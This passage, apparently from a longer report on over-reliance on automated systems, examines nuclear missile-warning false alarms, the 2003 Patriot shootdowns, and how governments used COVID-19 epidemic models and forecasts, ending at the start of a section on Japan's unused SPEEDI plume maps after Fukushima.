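| One sensor | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Two independent sensors that must agree | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| The same, with a tenth of false alarms shared | 98 | 1,081 | 8% |

A fairly small fault shared by two sources removes most of the benefit of comparing them. If the same program had interpreted both the satellite and the radar data, their agreement would be much weaker evidence than it seemed. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, raises a similar worry about AI. He knows of no evidence that a nuclear state plans to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he expects it to spread through the intelligence systems around them, where one model's error could pass into many others without leaders knowing that AI was involved.

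The base rate also changes with the political situation. If the chance of an attack on a given day rose to one in a hundred, an alarm from a single sensor would be real half the time instead of one time in a hundred, and officers would be right to take it more seriously. But leaders who wrongly thought an attack was near, as some in Moscow may have during the war scare of 1983, would give the same alarm far too much weight.

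### The official counts

Hart and Goldwater published the number of conferences for 1979 and the first half of 1980.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, for a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers held the 3,703 routine conferences because sensors had picked up harmless events or because somebody was moving or adjusting a sensor, so the total is not a count of false attacks. The 147 conferences on possible threats, which came about once every four days, are a better measure, though some concerned real missiles. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, mentions 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year. Officers quickly dismissed most of these because the missiles were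 flying in a harmless direction.

Four alarms in these 18 months escalated to a threat assessment conference. Two began with real objects. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the west coast misidentified part of an old rocket, falling out of orbit, as a missile from a submarine. The Pentagon telephoned William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". On 15 March 1980 Soviet submarines launched four missiles in a training exercise, and the computers' projection of where one might land looked unusual. The other two alarms, in November 1979 and June 1980, came from NORAD's computers.

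### Thule, 1960

The radar station at Thule, Greenland, began limited operation on 30 September 1960. Five days later it picked up echoes from the moon, which the system misidentified as a possible missile threat. According to Wainstein and colleagues, the system predicted no points of impact, and both NORAD and Strategic Air Command treated the alarm as false. Wainstein and colleagues do not say how long the alarm lasted. Engineers later improved the radar's filters.

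Other versions are more dramatic. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes a "frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers waiting on runways. Wright notes that accounts differ about whether the officers were calm or close to panic, and repeats a claim that the radar reported an attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. If the system did produce that figure, it probably described how well the echoes matched a missile's track. Calculating the probability of an attack would also have required an estimate of how often attacks happen. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, which made an attack on the United States less plausible.

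### The test data of November 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, with more than 200 missiles coming from submarines alone. Test data simulating an attack had entered the live warning display. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House and Pentagon memos, reports that the other command posts received some data directly from the sensors. Within a minute, their officers noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally but had detected no missiles. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

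By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, the latter without the president aboard. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Later accounts often say otherwise. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, and *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) also says that bombers and missiles were on full alert. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but his secret memo, based on a Pentagon inquiry days after the event, is better evidence than a summary from decades later. His timing is less certain, because a later National Security Archive posting says that NORAD concluded an attack was under way eight minutes after the missiles appeared.

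The most alarming version comes from the memoir of Robert Gates, the former CIA director. In it, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed nothing. Gates heard this from Brzezinski and published it in 1996, so the details may not be exact. If the story is right, Brzezinski believed the computer's warning but had insisted on confirmation before waking the president.

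Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape, but Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the head of the Air Force that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault and that the cause could have been human error, computer error or both.

The simulated attack was a shared fault like the one in the calculation above. It created false reports from several types of sensor at once, and NORAD's network sent them to the other command posts. An officer who looked only at the processed display would have seen what looked like strong confirmation of an attack. The direct lines from the sensors showed that the reports were false.

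### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a test message to check that its lines were working. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In the spring of 1980, a 46-cent chip in a device that prepared these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

The first false warning, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and nobody acted on it. The second, in the early morning of 3 June, was more serious. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another of Brown's memos to Carter, gives a timetable of that morning.

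| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 missiles, then 200 |
| Under 2 | Bomber crews receive orders to go to their aircraft and start the engines |
| 6 | The screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

The officers suspected an error from the beginning because the satellites and radars had detected nothing. The numbers also did not fit an attack. They changed at random and differed between command posts, and at one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. NORAD's own screen, which received its data by another route, showed no missiles.

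Even so, the false alarm set off actions that continued after the evidence had shown it was false. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling such a conference automatically led the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post, which took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no attack was coming.

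On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the error, the false warnings appeared again. Bomber crews started their engines once more, and this alert lasted 17 minutes.

NORAD then changed the test message so that it no longer resembled a warning, added error checks and installed a screen that let it see, for the first time, what it was sending to the other posts. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. These were sensible repairs, but some of the problems were older. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, testified in 1981 that the Air Force had accepted a deficient computer system in September 1979, two months before the first big false alarm. In 1985 GAO reported that false events "have not stopped".

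### Soviet and Russian alarms

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. It had mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket motors. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, explains why the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, thought the alarm was probably false. The Americans were unlikely to start a war with only five missiles, and he knew the system was new and had not been tested much.

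The false alarm is well established, but the account of Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later. In them he called his decision a fifty-fifty guess at best, and said he became sure only after enough time had passed without an explosion. His argument about the five missiles was sensible but not conclusive, since an attacker might begin with a few missiles aimed at command posts.

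Messmer's claim that Petrov saved the world from accidental nuclear escalation assumes that his superiors would have acted on a warning from one type of sensor. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and Miles found that the General Staff quickly accepted his judgement, which suggests that they had doubts of their own.

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights, and to Russian radar operators it resembled a missile from a submarine. The radars were working correctly, but a letter from Norway telling Russia about the launch in advance had not reached the radar crews. The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", a portable link to his commanders, for the first time. The alarm ended within minutes, once the radars showed that the rocket was not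 heading for Russia. Writers disagree about how seriously Yeltsin and his generals took it.

### Did anyone rely on the warnings too much?

The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 are weak cases of over-reliance. The systems were in use and produced wrong output, but the officers had better evidence and used it. The output did change some decisions, since crews started engines and aircraft took off. Brown defended these steps. In the 1950s and 1960s some nuclear-armed bombers were always in the air, but by 1980 they waited on the ground, so their crews had to react to every warning, however unlikely. Starting the engines was a small precaution that crews could easily reverse, like the extra border patrol in the invented example.

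The precautions carried some risk because the other side might notice them. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers could see an American alert and respond with their own, and an official would not rule it out. After the alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war in June 1980, and that the human part of the system had corrected the electronic part. The evidence supports them for those two alarms, but it is harder to show that people would always correct such errors. Four threat assessment conferences ended correctly in 1979 and 1980, but officers who got such decisions wrong one time in ten would still have about a two in three chance of getting four right in a row (0.9<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.66). The political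 scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same alarms could have ended worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. The senators also noticed an "air of confusion" on 3 June and asked whether the officers could have recognised a real attack that followed a burst of false data.

The war plans offer stronger evidence of over-reliance. In the late 1970s the United States added an option to launch its missiles before an incoming attack landed. According to Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command, this weakened the earlier safeguard of first confirming the attack. A president who chose the option would be relying almost entirely on the warning system. Odom objected in an autumn 1979 memo, published by the National Security Archive, arguing that the warning systems could not reliably show whether America's land-based missiles were under attack. The false alarms of the following months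 supported his argument.

Brown also told Carter in June 1980 that he did not want repeated false alarms to cause officers to ignore a real warning.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen in total. Messmer points out that this happened even though human operators took part in the decision to fire.

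Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were too broad, and that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. The crew had about a minute to decide. They had no link to the wider picture of friendly aircraft in the area, and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. In the second case, Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The system was reportedly in automatic mode when the crew readied the launchers, and it fired.

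Such mistakes were likely because coalition sorties far outnumbered Iraqi missiles. In the main phase of the war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened the areas that Patriot was defending. If the system had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on just one sortie in 10,000, it would have given about four false alarms for nine real ones.

| | American missile warning, 1979–80 | Patriot, 2003 |
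|---|---|---|
| Time to judge an alarm | About 6 to 30 minutes | About one minute |
| Training and experience | Officers dealt with false indications every day | The Tornado crew had learned to trust the system |
| Independent evidence | Direct lines from satellites and radars, and three other command posts | Very little beyond the unit's own radar |
| Default action | Start engines, launch command aircraft | Fire |

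Strategic Air Command reacted to the alarm of 3 June 1980 in under two minutes, almost as fast as a Patriot crew, so time alone does not explain the difference. Its first step was reversible, and a nuclear attack would have needed several more decisions by senior people. A Patriot crew could destroy an aircraft with a single decision or, in automatic mode, by not stopping the system from firing. Patriot crews also had less reason to doubt what they saw. Laboratory studies have documented automation bias, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no contrary evidence to look for.

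The Patriot settings made sense for a battle against many ballistic missiles, where a crew that waits for confirmation may let one through and lose the people it is protecting. In Iraq, nearly everything in the air was friendly, so the settings and training gave the computer's classification more weight than it deserved. That makes the shootdowns a much stronger case of over-reliance than the nuclear alarms. The British inquiry also concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

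## Epidemic models in 2020

An epidemic lasts months and a missile attack only minutes, but leaders facing an epidemic still have less time to act than they seem to. People who die of Covid-19 usually caught it about three weeks earlier, and infections may have doubled several times in those weeks.

In March 2020 the British and American governments used models to estimate how the COVID-19 epidemic would develop. In the most famous projection, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain if nobody did anything to stop the virus. The first wave killed far fewer. Critics say the model was wrong, while its defenders say the country avoided that many deaths by acting.

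### From the reproduction number to half a million deaths

The basic reproduction number, R<sub>0</sub>, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If R<sub>0</sub> is 2.4, ten cases lead to 24 more, and those 24 to about 58. Growth slows as more of the people exposed have already had the disease.

The simplest transmission model divides the population into three shares: S, who can still catch the disease; I, who are infectious; and z, who have recovered or died. Its equations are

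dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dz/dt = γI

where β is the rate at which an infectious person has contacts that could pass on the disease, and γ is the rate at which people stop being infectious. R<sub>0</sub> is β/γ. Infections grow as long as R<sub>0</sub> × S is greater than 1, so with R<sub>0</sub> at 2.4 they peak when S has fallen to 1/2.4, or 42 per cent. By then 58 per cent of people have caught the disease, but many of them are still infectious and the epidemic continues well past that point.

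Dividing the first equation by the third removes time and gives dS/dz = −R<sub>0</sub>S, which means that S = exp(−R<sub>0</sub>z). When the epidemic is over, nobody is infectious and S is 1 − z. The share of people who ever caught the disease is therefore the solution of

z = 1 − exp(−R<sub>0</sub>z)

The easiest way to solve this is to guess a value for z, put it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. Starting from 0.8, the values are 0.853, 0.871 and 0.876, and they settle at about 0.88. Great Britain has about 65 million people. If 0.9 per cent of infected people die, the number of deaths is

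65,000,000 × 0.879 × 0.009 ≈ 514,000

This is very close to the result in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), published on 16 March and usually called Report 9. The match is partly luck. Only 81 per cent of people caught the virus in the simulation, probably because people keep meeting the same relatives and colleagues, many of whom have already had it. At a fatality rate of exactly 0.9 per cent, that would mean about 474,000 deaths, so the simulated rate must have been slightly higher. For the United States, the simple calculation gives 2.6 million deaths and Report 9 gave 2.2 million, partly because Americans are younger on average.

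The death total depended much more on the fatality rate than on R<sub>0</sub>. Ferguson and colleagues gave a 95 per cent range of 0.4 to 1.4 per cent for the fatality rate. The last two rows of the table show their central result scaled in proportion to that rate.

| Assumption | Deaths in Great Britain with no action |
|---|---|
| R<sub>0</sub> = 2.0 | 410,000 |
| R<sub>0</sub> = 2.4, the central case | 510,000 |
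| R<sub>0</sub> = 2.6 | 550,000 |
| Fatality rate of 0.4% | About 230,000 |
| Fatality rate of 1.4% | About 790,000 |

### What the simulation added

The equation cannot show what happens if schools close but offices stay open, so Imperial used CovidSim, a program its researchers had adapted from an earlier model of pandemic influenza. CovidSim used census and commuting data to place a synthetic population's households, schools and workplaces on a map. In the model, about a third of infections happened at home, a third at school or work, and a third elsewhere.

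In Ferguson and colleagues' model, each policy changed the number of contacts people had in different places. For example, social distancing by the whole population reduced contacts at work by 25 per cent and in the wider community by 75 per cent, but increased contacts at home by 25 per cent. Ferguson and colleagues also had to guess how many people would comply, and assumed that 70 per cent of people with symptoms would isolate themselves and half of affected households would quarantine.

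They compared two strategies. Mitigation would slow the epidemic and protect the people most at risk while immunity built up. Suppression would bring the reproduction number below 1, so that infections fell, and keep it there until a vaccine arrived. The table gives their results for Great Britain with an R<sub>0</sub> of 2.4. The ranges in the suppression rows come from starting the measures at different numbers of intensive-care cases.

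| Policy | Deaths | Peak demand for critical-care beds |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 510,000 | 180,000 |
| Best mitigation: isolation, household quarantine, distancing by over-70s | About 250,000 | About a third of the above |
| Suppression without closing schools | 85,000–98,000 over two years | 9,700–11,000 |
| Suppression with school closures and household quarantine | 8,700–39,000 over two years | 1,200–4,900 |

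Britain could provide about 5,000 critical care beds in an emergency. On the paper's assumptions, mitigation could not work, because flattening the curve over one summer would not have spread the patients out enough. If 81 per cent of the population caught the virus, 4.4 per cent of them went to hospital and 30 per cent of those needed critical care, there would be about 695,000 critical patients. At ten days each, they would fill the beds for almost four years. Until a few days before the report, British planners had assumed half that demand, which would still have filled the beds for nearly two years.

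In the simulation, stricter measures could also save fewer lives if the government lifted them too soon. Three months of the best mitigation package cut total deaths by about half. When school closures were added for the same three months, the total reduction was only about 30 per cent, because fewer people became immune and a larger second wave followed. The suppression policies avoided this problem only by keeping distancing in force for most of two years.

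Several assumptions could have changed the choice between policies. The researchers assumed that children passed on the virus as easily as adults, which made school closures more effective in the model. They did not count extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals, and they left out economic and ethical implications, as they said in the paper. For the scenario without action, they also assumed that people would go on meeting as usual while hundreds of thousands died, though they called this unlikely. Behavioural scientists might have helped modellers with such questions, but links between the two groups' advisory committees were at first "non-existent", according to a leading modeller quoted in *Core decision-making and political governance* (Hallett, 2025), the second volume of a report by Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic.

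### The week of 16 March

British officials already knew the figure of half a million deaths. In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, her statement as the inquiry's chair, Hallett says that all four UK governments knew that up to 80 per cent of people could catch the virus in a reasonable worst case. At a fatality rate of 1 per cent, that is more than half a million deaths.

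On 5 March 2020, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) considered a paper from Imperial College on when to introduce measures. Channel 4 News' *UK government was advised to have lockdown two weeks earlier* (2020) described another paper, dated 9 March, in which Imperial's Steven Riley argued that the government should abandon mitigation in favour of intense measures such as a lockdown.

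Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they had ruled out mitigation for the UK only in the previous few days. Evidence from Italy and Britain had doubled the estimate of how many patients would need critical care, and the health service had become more certain how many beds it could provide. Officials were also learning of the danger to hospitals from other sources. Italian hospitals were already overwhelmed, and Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, later told MPs that on 14 March he and others had warned Boris Johnson that the health service would collapse under the current plan.

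On 16 March SAGE advised more social distancing as soon as possible, and Johnson asked the public that afternoon to stop all non-essential contact. Imperial's Report 9 came out the same day, too late for its publication to explain his decision, but officials had already seen similar results. SAGE's modelling subgroup, SPI-M-O, compared estimates from several universities, so its advice did not depend on Imperial alone. On 23 March Johnson ordered people to stay at home.

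SAGE's minutes for 16 March put the doubling time of British cases at five or six days. Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that it had been between 3.7 and 4.2 days, and that Report 9 had explored this range. In one week, infections grow 2.4-fold if they double every five and a half days, but 3.4-fold if they double every four.

Ferguson also said that the rule of waiting for independent groups to agree had delayed important advice. Imperial published its first estimate of the fatality rate on 11 February, but SPI-M-O did not include such estimates in its consensus statement until after 1 March. The rule protected ministers from relying on one faulty model, but it delayed the estimates by almost three weeks.

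Hallett found that the governments had reasonable grounds for the lockdown and no choice by then, but that their earlier failures had put them in that position. She called February "a lost month" and said that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, a reduction of 48 per cent. That figure is itself a scenario projection. It matches an estimate by Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), a team that included Ferguson, that an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths from 48,600 to 25,600. Their range for the lower figure was 15,900 to 38,400, so the number of lives saved could have been anywhere from about 10,000 to more than 30,000.

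On this evidence, the British government's main error in early 2020 was relying too little on epidemic models. Ministers had been warned of enormous loss of life but did not plan for the measures that might be needed. The lockdown is a weak example of over-reliance because hospital data and events in Italy also supported the decision, even if the slogan "following the science" suggested that the models had determined it.

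In the United States, Ferguson's group shared its results with the White House before publication. On 16 March President Donald Trump asked Americans to avoid gatherings of more than ten people for 15 days. Deborah Birx, the coordinator of the White House response, told reporters that day about a model that showed the value of such measures. But the virus was already spreading in Seattle and New York, and governors and local officials issued most of the binding orders. Six counties around San Francisco ordered residents to stay at home, also on 16 March. Report 9 probably strengthened the case for the federal guidelines, though nobody can say whether Trump would have refused them without it. He later said that 2.2 million people would have died without his policies, treating the report's scenario as a forecast.

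### Checking the code

Imperial published Report 9 without CovidSim's code. Ferguson admitted that the program was thousands of lines of undocumented code written more than 13 years earlier. When Imperial released a cleaned-up version in late April, programmers found that it could give different results from the same starting settings. Some called on governments to disregard it.

The modellers replied that CovidSim involves chance by design and that they averaged the results of several runs. That reasonably explains differences between random runs, but identical settings should still give identical results, and the developers fixed the faults that prevented this. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, later provided files for reproducing the report's tables. Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, ran the code for the checking service CODECHECK and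 got results that mostly differed by less than 5 per cent. The headline conclusions therefore did not come from a programming error, though his check could not show that the assumptions were right.

Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) tested CovidSim's assumptions in *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*. The program had 940 input parameters. They ran it many times with different input values and found that 19 parameters accounted for most of the variation in the results. The uncertainty in the output could be up to three times that in the inputs, so inputs known to within 10 per cent could leave the number of deaths uncertain by up to 30 per cent. The simulated deaths also matched the recorded deaths poorly.

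Report 9 included a limited sensitivity analysis. Its tables covered four values of R<sub>0</sub> and several dates for starting the measures, and the ranking of the policies hardly changed. Ministers could reasonably rely on the finding that mitigation would exceed hospital capacity several times over, since even a large error would not have reversed it. They had much less reason to trust the predicted number of deaths under suppression.

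### Comparing projections with outcomes

Comparing the projection of 510,000 deaths with the actual number does not show whether the model was right, because governments restricted contacts and people had begun to avoid each other before the law required it. If people cut their contacts by 40 per cent for the whole epidemic, the reproduction number would become 0.6 × 2.4 = 1.44, and the final-size equation would give z ≈ 0.54, or about 317,000 deaths. As a forecast, the original projection would then be too high by almost 200,000, even if the model and its inputs were exactly right.

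Researchers could still test Report 9's inputs, including its fatality rate. REACT-2, an Imperial-led antibody survey of about 100,000 adults, found that roughly 6 per cent of adults in England had been infected by the summer of 2020 and estimated a fatality rate of 0.9 per cent. The survey left out care homes, where many people died, so the rate in Report 9 was probably not too high.

The survey also settled a dispute about how many people had been infected. In March 2020 Lourenço, Paton and colleagues at Oxford had shown that the deaths so far would also fit an epidemic in which more than half of the British population had already caught a much milder virus. Only antibody tests could show whether this was right. The survey found that 6 per cent had been infected, so the epidemic was nowhere near its end.

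Report 9's suppression scenarios, which were the closest to what happened, were too optimistic, although critics usually accuse the report of exaggeration. With all four measures in force, the highest figure in its tables was 51,000 deaths in Great Britain over two years. Hallett's percentage implies that England alone had about 48,000 by 1 July 2020, under a lockdown stricter than anything in those scenarios. Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) reran CovidSim for their article *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* and found that an R<sub>0</sub> of about 3.5, compared with the maximum of 2.6 tried in Report 9, would have given a good forecast of the first wave.

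Sweden seemed a better test because it never imposed a general lockdown. In April 2020 Gardner, Willem and colleagues adapted Imperial's approach to Sweden in *Intervention strategies against COVID-19 and their estimated impact on Swedish healthcare capacity*. They projected at least 80,000 deaths by 1 July under the country's existing policy, but Sweden had about 5,500 by that date.

The Swedish government's policy changed little in those months, so the outcome is a fair test of the projection, which was about fifteen times too high. Its makers underestimated how far Swedes would reduce their contacts without being ordered to. Critics often wrongly attribute the projection to Imperial's own team. Sweden banned gatherings of more than 50 people and closed upper secondary schools, and many people worked from home, so it did not test the scenario of no action. By July, Sweden's death rate was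 roughly ten times Norway's, so its experience does not show that restrictions made no difference.

### IHME's curves

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington took a different approach. Its first model, released on 26 March 2020, did not simulate how people infect each other. It fitted a curve to the number of deaths:

D(t) = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

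D(t) is the total number of deaths per person by day t, p is the final total, β is the day on which daily deaths peak, α controls how steeply they rise, and erf is a standard S-shaped function. Most American states were still far from a peak, so IHME estimated its date using the dates of their distancing orders and data from places that were further ahead, at first mainly Wuhan.

Choosing this curve meant making the strong assumption that daily deaths would form a symmetrical bell, falling as fast as they rose, so that the final death toll would be twice the toll by the peak. Real epidemics under distancing often shrink slowly because the reproduction number is only a little below 1. If daily deaths double every three days before the peak and halve every 21 days after it, seven times as many people die after the peak as before it. The final toll is then eight times the toll by the peak, and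 a forecaster using the bell curve would predict only a quarter of it.

IHME at first expected about 81,000 American deaths by the summer, with a range of 38,000 to 162,000. By 8 April its forecast had fallen to about 60,000. Deaths passed that number at the end of the month. After IHME added a transmission model in early May, its forecast rose to about 134,000 deaths through 4 August. The actual number by that date was about 155,000, inside the first published range but outside the range of 8 April.

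The White House used IHME's model openly. On 31 March Birx presented a projection of 100,000 to 240,000 deaths with distancing, and she cited IHME's work in briefings that week. Trump had extended the distancing guidelines two days earlier, after his advisers showed him similar projections. On 20 April he told reporters the country was heading for 50,000 or 60,000 deaths. He had published a reopening plan by then, but he had wanted to reopen since March, before IHME released any projections. The low forecast may have made reopening look safer, but there is no good evidence that it changed the plan.

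*Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) tested IHME's early forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. About 5 per cent of results should fall outside a forecast's 95 per cent range. For forecasts only one day ahead, the number of deaths fell outside that range in up to 70 per cent of states. Later versions of the model did better on this test, mainly because their ranges were wider, but their central forecasts did not improve.

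IHME's director, Christopher Murray, said that hospitals had asked for the model to plan for a surge in patients, and that his team revised it as data arrived. A fitted curve may help a hospital decide how many beds to prepare for next week. But IHME also published national totals for the summer, with ranges that were too narrow, and its forecasts were easy to mistake for calculations of how the virus spread. These were faults of the model and of how IHME published it. The president made a separate error when he repeated the central figure without its range.

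### How well the American forecasts did

In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a university laboratory set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub to collect forecasts before the results were known. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, the hub had received more than 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022. These forecasts could be compared with real outcomes, which was never possible for Imperial's scenario of no action.

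Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, compared 28 models over 79 weeks. They looked at forecasts of weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead, and included a baseline that simply repeated last week's number. Their scoring rule rewards narrow ranges but penalises results outside them. For a single 95 per cent range from l to u,

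score = (u − l) + 40 × (distance of the result outside the range)

A lower score is better. If 210 people die, a forecast of 100 to 200 deaths scores 100 + (40 × 10) = 500, while a wider forecast of 50 to 250 scores 200. The full measure combines several ranges of different widths.

The Hub also combined all eligible forecasts into a single ensemble forecast, which the CDC used in its public communications. The table shows the ensemble, the baseline and some of the individual models. A perfectly calibrated model would have 95 per cent of results inside its range.

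| Model | Error compared with the baseline | Results inside the 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% |
| IHME's later transmission model | 0.79 | 59% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 87% |

The ensemble had 39 per cent less error than the baseline and was the only forecast to beat it in every state and territory. It was rarely the best forecast for a particular week and place, but seldom among the worst. Nine of the other models did no better than repeating last week's deaths. IHME's later model was more accurate than the baseline, but its uncertainty ranges were still much too narrow. Adding data on movement or demographics did not reliably improve a model.

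Even the ensemble was least reliable when leaders most needed it. Cramer and colleagues found that models generally predicted too few deaths when a wave was rising and too many when it was falling. In some waves, such as those in Florida and North Dakota, fewer than 80 per cent of actual death counts fell inside the ensemble's 95 per cent range. Compared with forecasts one week ahead, errors were about 76 per cent larger at four weeks and, for the two teams that regularly forecast that far, about three to four times as large at 20 weeks. A governor could have used the ensemble to plan the next week's hospital staffing, but it was a poor guide to whether schools should open the next term.

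*A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) compared 22 models and three ensembles for 2021. It found that a model with good central forecasts could still have misleading ranges. A leader who chose a model for its past accuracy could therefore have been badly misled about the risk of a much worse result.

### The chart of 4,000 deaths a day

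On 31 October 2020 Boris Johnson announced a second lockdown for England at a press conference where Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, showed a chart of winter scenarios from four groups of modellers. The highest curve, from Public Health England and Cambridge University, peaked at more than 4,000 deaths a day in December, and newspapers put that number in their headlines.

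The scenarios were about three weeks old and assumed no new restrictions, although the government had introduced regional restrictions in mid-October. The highest curve had also already proved too high. Carl Heneghan and Daniel Howdon, two academics who examined it, pointed out that it showed about 1,000 deaths a day by the beginning of November, when the real average was about 260. The Cambridge group itself had newer, lower estimates.

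Another slide at the press conference showed a six-week projection with an upper limit of about 1,500 deaths a day. Officials corrected that limit to about 1,000 a few days later. The UK's statistics regulator criticised the government for using figures without publishing the data and assumptions behind them. Vallance told MPs that he regretted it if the chart had frightened people. He and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said they had given more weight to the six-week projections than to the winter scenarios.

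The modellers had made the scenarios to explore what could happen, and officials used one in public after newer data had superseded it. Whoever chose the slide was therefore more at fault than the people who had calculated the curves. In March, SPI-M-O (2020) had told the government that its planning figures were "scenarios and not forecasts" and that a meaningful forecast was not yet possible. Television viewers who saw the October chart for a few seconds had little chance of recognising it as a scenario rather than a forecast.

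The chart probably did not cause the lockdown. Johnson had decided on it before the press conference. On 21 September, SAGE had recommended a short lockdown, and hospital admissions had been rising for weeks. Hallett thought that a lockdown in September might have shortened the second lockdown or even made it unnecessary, and she called the government's failure to learn from the spring "inexcusable". Deaths reached about 1,300 a day in January 2021, after a more transmissible variant had spread. That figure can't show whether the chart was right, because the chart assumed no lockdown and was made before the variant was known.

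### Ioannidis and the modellers

The best-known critic of the forecasts was John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford. On 17 March 2020, in the STAT article *A fiasco in the making?*, he warned that governments were making drastic decisions without reliable data. They did not know how many people had been infected, so they could not know how deadly the virus was. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, replied the next day that governments knew enough to act, because waiting for better data would let the epidemic grow until hospitals failed. Ioannidis was right that antibody surveys were urgent, but with infections doubling every few days, waiting for them would also have been dangerous.

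Later in 2020 Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner went further in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, blaming poor data, mistaken assumptions, a lack of transparency and a failure to consider the harm done by control measures. Some of these criticisms fit the models well. IHME's ranges were too narrow, Imperial released its code late, and the Swedish projection was badly wrong although its policy assumption roughly held. The charge of failure fits short-term forecasting less well, since the Hub's ensemble proved useful a few weeks ahead. Ferguson and colleagues had stated that they did not consider the economic effects of lockdowns. Governments were responsible for getting that analysis elsewhere, and Hallett found that none of the four British governments had examined those effects seriously enough.

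Readers also misread Ioannidis's March article, in which he calculated that if 1 per cent of Americans caught the virus and 0.3 per cent of those died, there would be about 10,000 deaths. He offered this as an illustration, much as Imperial had offered its scenario of no action, but opponents later quoted it as a failed prediction. It is fairer to compare the infection rate he assumed with the CDC's later estimate that about a quarter of Americans had been infected by the end of 2020.

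## A model left unused: SPEEDI and the Fukushima evacuation

British ministers in early 2020 relied too little on epidemic models, but they did hear about them. In March 2011, the System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information (SPEEDI) produced hourly maps of where radioactive material from the damaged Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant was likely to drift. Several Japanese agencies had the maps, but nobody used them to guide the evacuation. On 15 March, many people from Namie, a town just north of the plant, travelled northwest, the same direction as the plume.

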